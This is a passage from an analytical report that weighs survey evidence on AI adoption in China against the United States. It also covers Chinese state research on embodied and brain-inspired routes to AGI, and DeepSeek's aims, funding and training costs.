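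Another official figure is much lower. More than 30% of manufacturers with annual revenue above 20 million yuan (about $3 million) have adopted AI, according to Xinhua's *이미 제조업 30% 이상 적용...中, AI 기술 개발과 생태계 육성에 올인* (2026), an August article in Korean about MIIT's plans. Manufacturing is surely a key industry, since it is one of the sectors where the NDRC is building AI pilot bases.

The two numbers can both be right if they measure different things. Suppose an industry has 100 firms and the ten largest make 80% of its sales. If only those ten use AI, penetration is 10% by number of firms and 80% by sales. The NDRC might also be counting only leading firms, or the share of industries in which someone uses AI. In either case, a single pilot project could be enough for a firm or industry to count as using AI. Xinhua's *AI emerges as new growth engine for China's industries* (2026) reports that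 leading smart factories have embedded AI in over 70% of their operations. Officials pick these factories for their technology, so the figure is a poor guide to ordinary factories.

Western statistics have a low threshold too. French statisticians count a business as a user if it reports using at least one AI technology. *The Share of Enterprises Using Artificial Intelligence Tripled Between 2023 and 2025* (Lefebvre, 2026) reports that, by that standard, 18% of French businesses and 20% of EU businesses used AI in 2025. *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2026) puts the U.S. share at 17% to 20% between December 2025 and May 2026, based on a nationally representative survey conducted every two weeks.

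China's 30% is higher than any of these figures, but it leaves out small manufacturers and the whole service sector. For comparison, 58% of French companies with 250 or more employees used AI. Who answers a survey matters as much as which firms it covers. In *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), about 70% of the senior executives surveyed in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia said their firms used AI. Both that study and the Census survey include American firms, so differences in method alone can produce a gap far wider than most claimed gaps between China and America.

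### Surveys of firms

Surveys that cover both countries differ on which is ahead. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, collects several of them. In July 2024 the software company SAS and the pollster Coleman Parkes found that 83% of Chinese organisations used generative AI, against 65% of American ones, although a slightly larger share of American organisations had fully implemented it. A McKinsey survey from March 2025 found almost equal use, at 56% in Greater China and 57% in North America. The McKinsey figures appear to describe respondents' own use and not their firms', because each adds the share who used AI only for work (25% in Greater China, 15% in North America) to the share who used it both for work and privately (31% and 42%).

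Consultants find a wide gap between using AI and profiting from it. In July 2025 Accenture reported that 46% of Chinese firms used generative AI across functions and processes but only 9% gained significant value, according to Yicai's *Fewer Than One in 10 Chinese Firms Translate AI Adoption Into Productivity*. Accenture sells advice on digital projects, so it benefits if companies think they need help. But McKinsey's China head made the same complaint in April 2026. Caixin Global's *McKinsey's China Chief Explains Why Some Businesses Haven't Reaped the Benefits* (2026) also gives worldwide figures from a McKinsey survey: 90% of companies experiment with AI, 40% see financial returns and fewer than 10% have deployed it throughout the organisation. The problem is common across countries. In the four countries Yotzov and colleagues studied, more than 80% of firms had seen no effect on productivity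 or employment over the previous three years.

The most useful survey of Chinese firms covers only one city. The National Bureau of Statistics' survey team in Hefei asked 200 local manufacturers of all sizes about AI, and reported in August 2026 that 44.0% had cut costs by using it, by 7.1% on average. If the other firms saved nothing, the average saving across the whole group was about 3%. The firms estimated their own savings. The national average is probably lower, because Hefei is home to the speech-recognition company iFlytek and the city spent 2.167 billion yuan on AI support between 2021 and 2025.

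The same newspaper page carries a survey from Qingdao, where half of the medical institutions questioned had introduced AI products. The article does not give the number of institutions, but its percentages (50%, 60%, 20% and 80%) are all multiples of ten, as would be expected from a sample of about ten institutions, five of them using AI. Someone who heard only "50% of medical institutions" in a speech would not know how small the sample may be.

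### How many people use it

The China Internet Network Information Center, a state body that surveys internet use, found 602 million individual users of generative AI in December 2025, up 141.7% in a year (Cao 2026, *China records sharp rise in number of generative AI users*). This official count includes anyone who had used such a product in the previous six months, according to the newsletter China Innovation Watch. The newsletter calculates that China, with 42.8% of its population using generative AI, is behind the United States, where the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis put use at 54.6% of working-age adults in late 2025.

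That comparison is unfair to China because China's percentage includes infants and the very old. CSIS's figures imply that China has about 977 million people of working age. The share of them who use AI would be 62% if all 602 million users were of working age, and 43% if working-age people used AI no more than anyone else. The true figure is presumably between the two, as is the American one, so we can't tell from these data which country is ahead.

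Microsoft's estimate is far lower. It put AI use in China at 15.4% of the working-age population in November 2025, against 26.3% in the United States. It later put China at 16.3% for the second half of that year. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates that one person in six worldwide uses generative AI, so China is about average. The American figure was 31.3% by early 2026, according to Campus Technology's *Global AI Use Rises as Adoption Gap Continues to Widen* (2026).

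16.3% of 977 million people is about 159 million users, roughly a quarter of the official count. Microsoft scales up anonymised data from its own platforms to each country's population. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) cautions that coverage is limited in parts of China. Microsoft's estimate is probably much too low, because many Chinese people use AI through phone apps from ByteDance, Alibaba or Tencent, which Microsoft can't easily observe.

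At the other extreme, S&P Global Market Intelligence's *China leads the charge in GenAI adoption in Asia-Pacific* (2026) reports that 89% of online adults in China had used AI tools in the past year, compared with 86% in India and 79% in South Korea. India's high figure suggests that the respondents were keener internet users than most. Of the Chinese users, 51% used AI both privately and for work, so at least 45% of the online adults surveyed used it for work. That is fairly close to McKinsey's 56%.

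None of these surveys shows how many people use AI regularly, and promotions can inflate the counts. Before the Chinese new year in February 2026, Alibaba and Tencent spent heavily to attract users, and customers ordering through Alibaba's Qwen app overwhelmed bubble tea shops. A six-month count would include someone who opened Qwen once to buy a cheap drink. The Wire China (2026) notes that companies are also building AI into existing platforms, so it is hard to tell who seeks it out.

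On 13 February the market regulator told Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and others to control their promotions, because it feared another ruinous price war. Giveaways attract users, so this suggests the regulator cared about more than user numbers.

### Jeffrey Ding's implementation gap

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has made the best-known case that China is weak at adoption. *China's AI Implementation Gap* (Ding, 2024) begins with the economists' idea of a general-purpose technology, such as electricity. Such a technology keeps improving, has uses in a wide range of industries, and brings its benefits only after those industries have innovated themselves. Factories, for example, had to reorganise before electric power made them much more productive.

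Ding infers that great powers gain more from spreading such technologies than from inventing them. The United States did not dominate the main innovations in electricity and chemicals between 1870 and 1914. Ding argues that it rose because it applied machine tools and interchangeable parts in almost every branch of manufacturing, and so grew faster than Britain or Germany. In an interview with the *South China Morning Post*, excerpted in climateerinvest's *China vs. USA* (2026), Ding adds that the Soviet Union was a leading innovator in electricity, but that by 1970 electricity had spread furthest in the United States. Even there, the productivity gains came four decades after the first dynamo.

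Ding calls the resulting contest a "diffusion marathon" that lasts decades and has no finish line, in contrast to a sprint to AGI. A country does well in it if small businesses in Qinghai or Iowa can use what Tsinghua or Stanford invents.

The argument depends on AI behaving like electricity. If AI soon speeds up its own development, as the dominance doctrine holds, a country that was good at adoption might not have time to benefit. The historical evidence is also limited, because there have been only a few industrial revolutions and the United States had other advantages in the second one, including a huge domestic market and cheap raw materials.

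Ding's evidence on China is easier to check. Much of it was already old in 2024 and is about how well earlier digital technologies had spread there.

| Subject | Ding's evidence in 2024 | Later evidence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | Many companies did not really use large models (2023) | Individual users rose from 249 million to 602 million during 2025; 46% of firms use it across functions, in Accenture's survey | Large for individuals, uncertain for firms |
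| Factory robots | Businesses were slow to adopt them (2019) | 2,027,200 in operation in 2024, against 393,700 in the United States | Large |
| Cloud computing | Less than half the American rate (2018) | CSIS still describes adoption as relatively low | Little sign of catching up |
| Small and medium-sized firms | Under a tenth had begun projects using data-based predictions (2020) | The official 30% for manufacturers leaves out the smallest | Unknown |
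| Skilled workers | Fewer than half as many AI practitioners as the United States, and a shortage of 5 million | No comparable count | Unknown |
| Productivity | Growth of 0.7% a year in 2009–2018, down from 2.8% in the previous decade | Cost savings in Hefei, but no national estimate of AI's effect | Not demonstrated |

China's lead over the United States is clearest in factory robots. China has many more factory workers, but it also has more robots per worker. The International Federation of Robotics counted 470 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees in China in 2023, and 295 in the United States. This shows that Chinese manufacturers can adopt a complicated technology quickly. The robot figures are weaker evidence about AI, because most factory robots repeat a fixed programme.

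Cloud computing matters because it lets small firms rent AI without buying servers. According to McKinsey's *Public cloud in China*, Chinese organisations spent about 14% of their IT budgets on cloud services in 2017, compared with about 29% for American ones. Commonly quoted figures for cloud use, about 28% in China and about 60% in the United States, have a similar ratio but add little because they lack a clear definition. The research firm Forrester found that 92% of Chinese enterprises used a mix of public and private cloud in 2026, but iTnews Asia's *China's cloud maturity drives focus on governance and AI innovation* indicates that Forrester surveyed people who make decisions about cloud services, so it probably missed firms that use none.

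Low cloud use may be less of an obstacle than it was in 2018, because a company can now run an open-weight model on its own machines. Sinocities' *The "Low trust-Open Source" Paradox of AI Adoption in China* describes how many Chinese companies prefer to do this because they don't trust outsiders with their data. But they still have to bring their scattered data together, and they need servers and engineers. A large state company can manage that, but renting cloud services would usually be easier for the small firms that Ding worries about.

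Hao Chen of Harvard's Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia is more optimistic about China's capacity. In the institute's *Q&A with Hao Chen*, he describes the system he has studied with Meg Rithmire of Harvard Business School. Central guidance passes down through local governments, state investors fund companies that apply AI, and big manufacturers agree to try the products. Harvard's D^3 Institute cites an example from their paper, in which the city of Liuzhou invested 200 million yuan in the robot maker UBTECH to bring its machines into local car supply chains. Chen expects that humanoid robots could follow the path of solar panels and electric cars, with rapid growth and then overcapacity, though he says the robots still need much improvement.

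The two scholars are partly describing different things. Chen's examples are large manufacturers, backed by officials, in rich or industrial cities. Ding judges AI use by what happens in ordinary firms that no official visits, and the published statistics hardly cover those firms. On present evidence, Ding's 2024 description is out of date for consumers and large factories but may still be right for small businesses.

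### Chinese models abroad

Chinese models have spread abroad with much less help from officials. The Wire China reported that by mid-2025, developers on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face were downloading more models from China than from any other country. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) puts the Chinese share at about 17% of downloads over the preceding year, just ahead of the American companies' 16%. Xinhua claims more than 10 billion downloads worldwide for Chinese open models, including repeats. Downloads can overstate or understate use, because automated systems may fetch the same file thousands of times, while a company that downloads a model once can serve millions of customers with it.

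Named users are better evidence. CSIS notes that Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. The joint House report of November 2026, which also accused Chinese laboratories of extracting American capabilities, added the delivery company DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, the two Republican committee chairs behind the report found that American firms chose Chinese models because they were cheap, easy to customise and good. The chairs called this a security risk that would take years to undo, and wanted to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They had a political reason to stress the danger, but no obvious reason to exaggerate the models' quality.

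It is less clear that Beijing planned this success. The government has favoured open-source software generally since the 2017 plan, and the NDRC now presents open AI as a global public good. The USCC leaves open whether China chose its approach for strategic reasons or adopted it out of necessity.

The companies' behaviour suggests that they release open models mainly for commercial reasons. BOFIT (2026), a Bank of Finland institute that studies emerging economies, explains that developers hope to gain market share with open models and then sell cloud and support services. An employee of a cloud company told Sinocities that open release was simply another form of price-cutting. Baidu changed its policy under such competitive pressure. Robin Li defended closed models in 2024, but the company opened its Ernie models in mid-2025, after DeepSeek's free models had become popular. Alibaba kept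 its largest model of September 2025, Qwen3-Max, closed while publishing smaller ones. If the state had ordered companies to open their models, Baidu would have been slow to comply and Alibaba would have complied only in part.

Officials probably noticed a success and adopted it as policy. A clearer test would come if the government stopped the leading companies from closing their best models or from giving models away.

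### What adoption reveals about aims

Rinehart (2025), in *China's AI Strategy*, argues that China's race is to embed AI throughout its economy as quickly as possible, and bases this on Xi's instructions and the mood at the 2024 legislative session. Adoption statistics can't confirm this claim about China's priorities. A government can put adoption first and still fail if its small firms lack engineers or its censors delay new products. A country can also adopt AI widely while its laboratories race for the frontier. In the United States, about half of working-age adults use generative AI, and American companies are racing harder than anyone. A high adoption rate in China is therefore about as likely if the country is racing for the frontier as if it is putting adoption first, and the same is true of a low rate.

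Chen sees no contradiction between pursuing AGI and spreading AI through the economy, because a model that understood the physical world would solve many of the problems holding back factory robots. So even a government that wanted only better factories would have some reason to pay for frontier research.

Officials' responses to the obstacles to adoption are more informative. China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026) reports that Yang Chao, a researcher at the State Council's Development Research Center, said in November 2026 that the main obstacles in manufacturing were strict data and reliability requirements, the variety of production settings, and cost, rather than limitations in large models. A stronger model would do little about most of these. The NDRC has set up more than 30 pilot bases to work on such problems, and has pushed state-owned companies to open over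 1,000 of their operations to AI suppliers. This work helps businesses such as steel mills but does almost nothing for a laboratory trying to reach AGI, so it is evidence that part of the government wants adoption for its own sake. However, it costs little compared with frontier training, and a state could easily afford both.

There are also limits to how much officials prioritize adoption. Wang told reporters in July that the NDRC would watch AI's effect on employment and promote AI first in dangerous, dirty and heavy work. Singer warns in *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire* that putting AI into every part of society could accelerate unrest. If unemployment rose and officials slowed AI+ to protect jobs, that would be evidence that they don't put adoption above everything else.

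The statistics are most useful for judging claims about China's ability to use AI. They contradict the idea that China can invent AI but not use it, though they don't support the common claim that it has already beaten America at adoption. A national survey of firms of every size, with separate figures for trials and daily use, could settle much of that argument. It wouldn't show what the government would do if hospitals, factories and frontier laboratories all needed the same scarce chips.

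## Wuhan and the state laboratories' other routes to general AI

William Hannas, formerly the CIA's senior expert on open-source analysis of China, thinks spreading AI through the economy is one of China's routes to AGI. He and his colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) argue that the Chinese state is pursuing AGI by methods that American companies mostly neglect. If they are right, China could be serious about AGI without building the largest training clusters.

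### The Wuhan project

*Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes two projects in the city's East Lake High-tech Development Zone, also called Optics Valley. In May 2021 the zone, Huawei and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation announced a "General Artificial Intelligence Platform" to bring AI into local industry, commerce and science. The institute later led a new research centre, Wuhan AI Research, with a planned staff of 200. The centre helps develop Zidong Taichu, a large model that handles images and sound as well as text. A computing centre in the zone provides processing power, and by September 2024 it was serving 300 companies and had worked with them on more than 200 AI applications.

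Peking University opened its own AI institute in the zone in November 2022 to build a "large-scale social simulator", a virtual copy of the district with simulated residents. The chief scientist is Zhu Songchun, who left the University of California, Los Angeles, in 2020 and also directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. The simulator's first version appeared in October 2024. Zhu expected officials to use it to monitor population flows, and Global Times' *AI social simulator released* (2024) mentioned uses in transport, public safety and preventing school bullying.

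Hannas and his co-authors believe the two projects are becoming one system, which would help run the city, learn from its inhabitants and develop into AGI. They expect Beijing to extend it to other cities if it shows promise. Their evidence for the merger is mostly a forum in October 2024 whose theme covered both industry and social governance. The evidence for a national plan is also indirect. Wuhan AI Research has a slogan about serving the whole country, and the government has started other national programmes in Wuhan, including a network of centres for new technology companies in 1987.

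The study draws mainly on local newspapers, government websites, the institutes' own pages and an undated 84-page brochure. These are good sources for who founded what and when, but poor ones for how well anything works, because the city and the institutes both gain from looking successful. For example, the city's count of 995 "AI enterprises" in 2023 includes firms that merely use AI services.

The study names many state backers but gives no budgets. Hannas and colleagues quote a January 2025 funding guide from the National Natural Science Foundation of China as confirmation of state support for the simulator. In the quoted passage, the foundation asks for realistic simulations in which AI agents can interact, but does not mention Wuhan.

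Computing power gives a better idea of the project's size. The Wuhan AI Computing Center had a capacity of 400 petaflops (400,000 trillion calculations a second) in September 2024. One Nvidia H100, a standard American training chip, delivers roughly one petaflop at the precision commonly used for training. If the centre's figure is for the same precision, its capacity equals about 400 such chips, while American companies were then building clusters of 100,000. Wuhan's computing centres were due to reach a combined 30,000 petaflops in 2025, but they also serve universities, telecoms companies and ordinary businesses.

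### Why some Chinese scientists doubt language models

A language model learns mainly by predicting the next word, or part of a word, in enormous amounts of text. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) collects reasons why prominent Chinese scientists think this will not be enough for AGI. Zhu argues that such models lack a cognitive architecture and reason poorly about causes and mathematics. He compares China's achievements with these models to climbing Everest when the goal is the Moon. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University thinks they use computing power inefficiently and don't truly understand the physical world. Zheng Qinghua, president of Tongji University, adds that they can lose old skills while learning new ones and can't detect their own errors.

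Some of the critics still see a role for large models. Tang Jie, the Zhipu co-founder, believes there is still much to gain from making models larger, but that human-level AI will also need to be "embodied in the world". Zhu has softened his position. In March 2025 he described large models as something like the human subconscious, and said his own team would build reasoning and decision-making on top of them.

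Language models were solving famous open problems in mathematics by late 2026, so weak mathematical reasoning is no longer a good reason to abandon them. The criticism about the physical world has held up better. In August 2026 *Beijing Daily* still said the industry's central problem was that robots performed well in the laboratory but failed in real settings.

The CSET team also searched for Chinese research on these weaknesses. They found 78 papers, kept 63 and highlighted 24. Several of the 24 propose ways to improve language models, such as more efficient methods of adapting them to new tasks. The list shows that Chinese researchers know the models' flaws, but many are trying to fix them rather than abandon the approach.

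Western scientists such as Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus have made similar criticisms for years. CSET considers China distinctive because the state pays for the alternatives.

### How an embodied system learns

A robot learning to pick up a paper cup records the scene with cameras and touch sensors. A program called a world model predicts what will happen if the gripper closes with a certain force. If the robot tries this and crushes the cup, the difference between the prediction and the result corrects the world model, and the failure makes the robot less likely to grip so hard next time. A language model can train on thousands of descriptions of paper cups without ever getting this kind of correction.

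Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab found versions of this loop across Chinese companies, universities and state laboratories. Qian writes in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that many researchers hope repeating the loop will eventually produce human-level intelligence. Supporters also expect robots to share what they learn, so that if one robot crushed a cup, thousands of others would improve their grip.

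The method is slow because a real robot needs several seconds for each attempt and can break things, while software can run many attempts at once. Chinese researchers therefore also use virtual worlds, and count programs that act in them as embodied. Even so, Qian expects this loop to close far more slowly than the one American companies are pursuing, in which AI writes the code for better AI. Someone who thought AGI was two years away would have little reason to prefer the slower route, unless a lack of chips ruled out the faster one. Huang Tiejun, a founder of the state-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has long expected AGI in about 2045, according to Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*

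The Wuhan simulator is an odd example of embodied learning. *Large Social Simulator*, a developer's page, describes a system that uses records of people's movements to infer whether they value speed, safety or convenience, and then predicts where they will go. This is closer to a language model learning from people's writing than to the robot learning from crushing a cup.

### How brain-inspired AI works

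The artificial neurons in a language model pass numbers to one another. During training, backpropagation compares the model's output with the right answer, then works backwards through the network to adjust billions of connections. Xu Bo of the Institute of Automation and the neuroscientist Pu Muming consider this approach resource-intensive and unlike the brain, which has many types of neuron and selective connections between them.

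Zeng Yi's laboratory in Beijing uses one alternative, the spiking neural network. Each neuron accumulates charge from incoming pulses, gradually leaks it, and sends a pulse of its own only when the charge reaches a threshold, so the timing of pulses carries information. Suppose the threshold is 10, each incoming pulse adds 4, and 1 unit leaks away at every time step. Three pulses on successive steps bring the charge to 4, then 7, then 10, and the neuron fires. If the same pulses arrive four steps apart, the charge drains away each time and never exceeds 4.

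Learning can also depend on timing. If one neuron regularly fires just before another, the connection between them grows stronger, and if it fires just after, the connection weakens. Each connection adjusts using only local information, so the network could in principle keep learning while it works. A suitable chip would also save power, since neurons that aren't firing use little.

Large spiking networks have been hard to train to match ordinary ones, partly because backpropagation doesn't work well with all-or-nothing pulses. In September 2025 the Institute of Automation released SpikingBrain, a pair of language models that use some of these ideas. Its researchers made the smaller one by converting a conventional language model from Alibaba's Qwen family.

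### The argument that adoption leads to AGI

In August 2025 CSET responded to former Google chief Eric Schmidt and retired US general Jack Shanahan, who had praised China for applying AI while the United States fixated on AGI. CSET agreed that China was ahead in applying AI, but said China had "by no means de-emphasized" AGI and was pursuing both at once. That December, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025) developed the point in *China's Embodied AI*, writing that in the Chinese view one goal "entails the other". Their argument has five premises.

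| Premise | Support | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| The Chinese state wants AGI | The Five-Year Plan promises to explore paths to general AI, and the science foundation funds research on it | The promise has no budget or deadline |
| Language models alone will not reach AGI | Many leading Chinese scientists think so | Their evidence is partly out of date |
| Systems that learn by acting in the world can get there | People and animals learn this way | Nobody has yet built a general system like this |
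| Adoption gives such systems the experience they need | Robots, cars and city services produce new data | The data has to reach a system that learns from it |
| China is adopting AI on a large scale | AI+, and China's two million factory robots | Most of those robots repeat a fixed programme |

If all five are true, every new robot in a factory brings AGI a little closer, and the government doesn't have to choose between the two goals. The argument depends most on whether experience from ordinary use reaches a system that learns from it. A steel mill can use AI to inspect its products without sending any data to a laboratory. Chinese companies also don't trust outsiders with their data, which makes a shared learning system even harder to build.

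The argument is also stronger for robots than for most of AI+. A chatbot that helps clerks with forms produces more text, which language models already have plenty of.

### Objections and replies

"General" in these projects' names may only mean multi-purpose, as it often does in Chinese. That is plausible for the 2021 platform, which existed to serve local businesses, but it does not fit Zhu's work. He requires a general system to handle tasks that nobody defined in advance, set itself new tasks and act on its own values. The National Library of Standards' October 2024 guide to grading embodied systems has AGI as its highest level.

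Research institutes everywhere use grand terms to attract funds, and by 2023 Chinese ministries and cities had already attached "general AI" to ordinary projects. In partial reply, Logogram argues that the scientists' remarks about AI's dangers were mostly in Chinese and for audiences in China, so they were probably not meant to mislead foreigners. The same is true of much of what CSET quotes. But those audiences include the officials who award grants.

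Qian finds that some state-backed laboratories also disguise their aims in the opposite direction, presenting research on AGI as a contribution to AI+ because that is what the government wants to hear. If so, official documents could understate what scientists are attempting, and the scientists would be pursuing AGI more eagerly than the government that pays them. Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled" and thinks officials support robots mainly because the workforce is shrinking. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, likewise lists growth and economic and military power among the benefits policymakers see in embodied AI, and adds AGI only as a possibility.

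The scientists have access to China's top leaders. Qian identifies the expert who lectured the Politburo in April 2025 as Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University. Zheng thinks AGI has to cope with real surroundings and real people as well as process data. The published summary of the session left out general AI, so the leaders may have been more interested in practical uses than in the theory.

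The funding is harder to assess. Beijing's city government wants an embodied AI industry worth 100 billion yuan ($13.8 billion) by 2027, with some 10,000 robots in use, but that is a business target, not a research budget. CSET responds to doubts about the small sums by saying that another method might need far less computing power. It compares the situation to solar panels, where early state support helped China dominate the world market. But China's solar companies were improving a product that already worked, whereas nobody knows whether embodied or brain-inspired AI can become general.

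A cheap programme is also weak evidence of racing, because a government would fund several lines of research whether it was set on reaching AGI first or just wanted better factories and some insurance against a surprise.

### What the programmes had produced by late 2026

The simulator remained a local experiment in September 2025. *Science杂志报道中国科研团队AGI突破* (2025) ("*Science* Magazine Reports Chinese Research Team's AGI Breakthrough"), published by the Wuhan institute (北京大学武汉人工智能研究院), describes a system that uses anonymised data from a district of 1.18 million people. Zhu's plan has three stages, from communities to cities to whole civilisations, and work was still on the first two stages, in one city. Although the account is promotional, it reports no test of the simulator's forecasts against what later happened in the district.

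Tsinghua's AgentSociety, which CSET presents as further development of the Wuhan idea, simulates how inflammatory messages spread, among other things. An academic journal accepted the paper in 2026. The result is real, but it is not evidence for a route that avoids language models, because AgentSociety uses them to drive its simulated people (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2025).

Another Peking University institute has deployed a system in local government. 环球网's *北京大学城市治理研究院发布城市治理大模型UGGPT* (2026) ("Peking University's Institute of Urban Governance Releases Urban Governance Model UGGPT") describes its use in Cao county, Shandong, which has 1.7 million people. The system, an agent built on a large model, looks up laws, suggests how to handle disputes and adjusts to the results. Nobody involved presents it as a step towards AGI.

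Zhu's Beijing institute moved from simulation to hardware in August 2026. According to *China Science Daily*, its robot Tong Xiaoyu gave a slide presentation at a Beijing robot conference, answered interruptions and resumed where it had stopped. It runs the same software as Tong Tong, a virtual child introduced in 2024 that the institute says has grown from age three to six. This is progress on the embodied route, though a staged presentation is an easy test of general intelligence.

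Private companies have given robots more demanding work. *Beijing Daily* reported that robots from Galbot, a Beijing start-up, had moved materials at the battery maker CATL around the clock for more than three months without remote control. Galbot's newest method lets a robot adapt to a new workplace by watching a few videos of people doing the job. This avoids much of the slow physical trial and error that is supposed to lead embodied systems to AGI.

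The state-backed result that looks most like a step towards AGI came from the American approach. In September 2025 the Shanghai Innovation Institute reported a system that recorded how AI agents used software tools and fed the records back into training. The system also found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. Qian considers this an attempt at recursive self-improvement, although the institute described the work in terms of AI+.

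Zhu doesn't think China has taken his route. In July 2026 he appeared at the World AI Conference in Shanghai for the first time since 2019, after years in which large models had dominated the event. His warning to the industry is the headline of 晓静's (2026) report, *朱松纯：中国AI产业，不要被“马斯克信仰”带偏* ("Zhu Songchun: China's AI Industry Should Not Be Led Astray by 'Musk Faith'"). But interest in the alternatives is growing. The Beijing Academy's conference in June gave brain-inspired AI its own session and held its first full-day forum on neuroscience, according to 环球网's *2026智源大会闭幕,全景展现AI从数字世界迈向物理世界* (2026) ("2026 BAAI Conference Closes, Showing AI's Move from the Digital to the Physical World").

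On this evidence, Chinese state institutes are seriously researching AGI by several routes, and the government tolerates and partly funds them. The evidence that the government plans to turn adoption into AGI is much weaker. Hannas and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell how much of the embodied research will speed up AGI and how much will just produce more useful robots. Their case would be much stronger if officials required factories, robot makers and cities to send data to a common model, or gave one of these institutes scarce chips that commercial companies wanted.

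## DeepSeek, a laboratory that aims at general AI

DeepSeek, a private company in Hangzhou, is pursuing AGI with language models, which Zhu Songchun distrusts. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, expects these models to help build their successors first and master robots last, the reverse of the order that embodied-AI researchers prefer. Liang has called AGI the goal since at least 2024, and the company's decisions since then give some indication of how serious he is.

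### From a hedge fund to V4.1

Liang studied AI at Zhejiang University and made a fortune with High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades by computer. He started DeepSeek in 2023 as a hobby, according to *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek* (Ma, 2025). High-Flyer funded it entirely and already owned 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, a stock that otherwise only China's technology giants had. These details come from *Deepseek*, ChinaTalk's annotated translation of an interview Liang gave in July 2024.

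Two months before that interview, the company had released V2, which cost 1 yuan per million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). That was about a seventieth of the price of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, and ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent soon cut their prices. V3 followed in December 2024. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which works through a problem in writing before answering. According to *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026), R1's success cut the value of American technology shares by $1 trillion. DeepSeek released V4 in 2026, and by October it had a newer, lighter model, V4.1 Flash.

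### Liang's words and the company's choices

"Our destination is AGI," Liang said in the 2024 interview. DeepSeek then had no outside investors to impress and no consumer products to advertise, so the remark is more credible than the usual founder's pitch. But the company was competing for young researchers, and an ambitious goal helps recruit them.

A fuller statement comes from an online meeting with investors on 20 May 2026, a text of which leaked in July. Huxiu, a Chinese business site that published the text, warned that software had transcribed the recording and AI had edited the transcript, so names and numbers could be wrong. DeepSeek has not confirmed the text, but the gist is probably reliable. 李 and 温 (2026), in *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* ("What Did Liang Wenfeng Discuss in a Closed-Door Meeting of 3 Hours and 44 Minutes?"), reported that an institutional investor in DeepSeek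 vouched for the text. Liang was also annoyed enough by the leak to suspend a new funding round, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *DeepSeek pauses fundraising after founder's leaked comments go viral*.

Liang described AGI as a staircase. The step in 2025 was reasoning in writing, and the step in 2026 was agents. The next step is continual learning, the ability to learn on the job as an employee does, without someone supplying all the background for every task. Liang admitted that nobody had a working method for this. Once someone finds one, he expects AI to develop its own next version, and robots to follow. In the English extracts in The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*, Liang says that DeepSeek builds each model primarily for its own use, because that is the fastest way to build the next one. This is close to the recursive self-improvement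 that worries American strategists. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* points out that Liang did not discuss its dangers during the four-hour meeting.

DeepSeek's choice of products mostly fits this plan. It does not make video or 3D generators, which Liang thinks are irrelevant to intelligence, and in 2025 it considered shutting down its consumer products. Among agents, it prioritizes those that write code.

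Pricing is a better test, because low prices cost the company money. Liang said that DeepSeek sets prices so that a new batch of servers pays for itself in ten months. If the servers last five years, they would bring in six times what they cost, so DeepSeek is not selling at a loss. But Liang also believes that customers would use almost as much at twice the price. If so, DeepSeek is giving up nearly half the revenue it could earn. This restraint is partly good business. Other companies can run DeepSeek's open-weight models, but 李 and 温 quote Liang as saying that the low price leaves them no profit in doing so.

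Liang's hiring and management look more like those of a research institute than of a company in a race. The V2 team consisted of people trained in China, mostly recent graduates and doctoral students. Staff rarely work overtime and choose their own projects for about half their time. Liang thinks pressure spoils research. If he is right, this may be the quickest way to AGI, but ChinaTalk found that he did not sound like someone racing against time.

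DeepSeek publishes its methods and releases its models' weights, and Liang promised investors that it would do the same with its strongest models. Someone who believed that the first owner of AGI would dominate everyone else would not do this. Liang argued instead that AI might one day account for 10% of the world's economy, and that anyone who tried to keep all of that would fail. Liang's stated goal for now is to cut the Americans' lead to six months, or even three, with a fraction of their computing power, according to one of the summaries on 凤凰网, the website of the broadcaster Phoenix. By this account, DeepSeek wants AGI badly but is not yet trying to overtake the Americans.

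Liang's words and actions diverge most on funding. In 2024 he had no plans to raise money and said the real problem was the ban on shipments of advanced chips. 华尔街见闻's *4小时、118个回答，梁文锋内部交流回应一切* ("Four Hours, 118 Answers") mentions an earlier principle of "no fundraising, no listing, no commercialisation". In 2026 DeepSeek raised about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) in one round and 105.5 billion in the next. Liang told investors the first round was meant to keep the team together. That is plausible, because other companies were trying to hire DeepSeek's researchers and a funding round puts a price on any shares they hold.

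Liang also kept control. He personally put about 20 billion yuan into the first round, according to Jiang (2026), *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*. Few people who talk about AGI have invested so much of their own money in it. Still, DeepSeek now has shareholders who will eventually want a return, and Liang assured them that it could survive by selling access to its models if technical progress stopped.

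### What V3's $5.6 million covered

After R1 appeared, many people concluded that DeepSeek had built a leading model for less than $6 million. The number comes from the company's technical report on V3. The final training run used 2.788 million chip-hours (one chip working for one hour) on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, which would take about 57 days without a break. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, which gives a total of $5.576 million.

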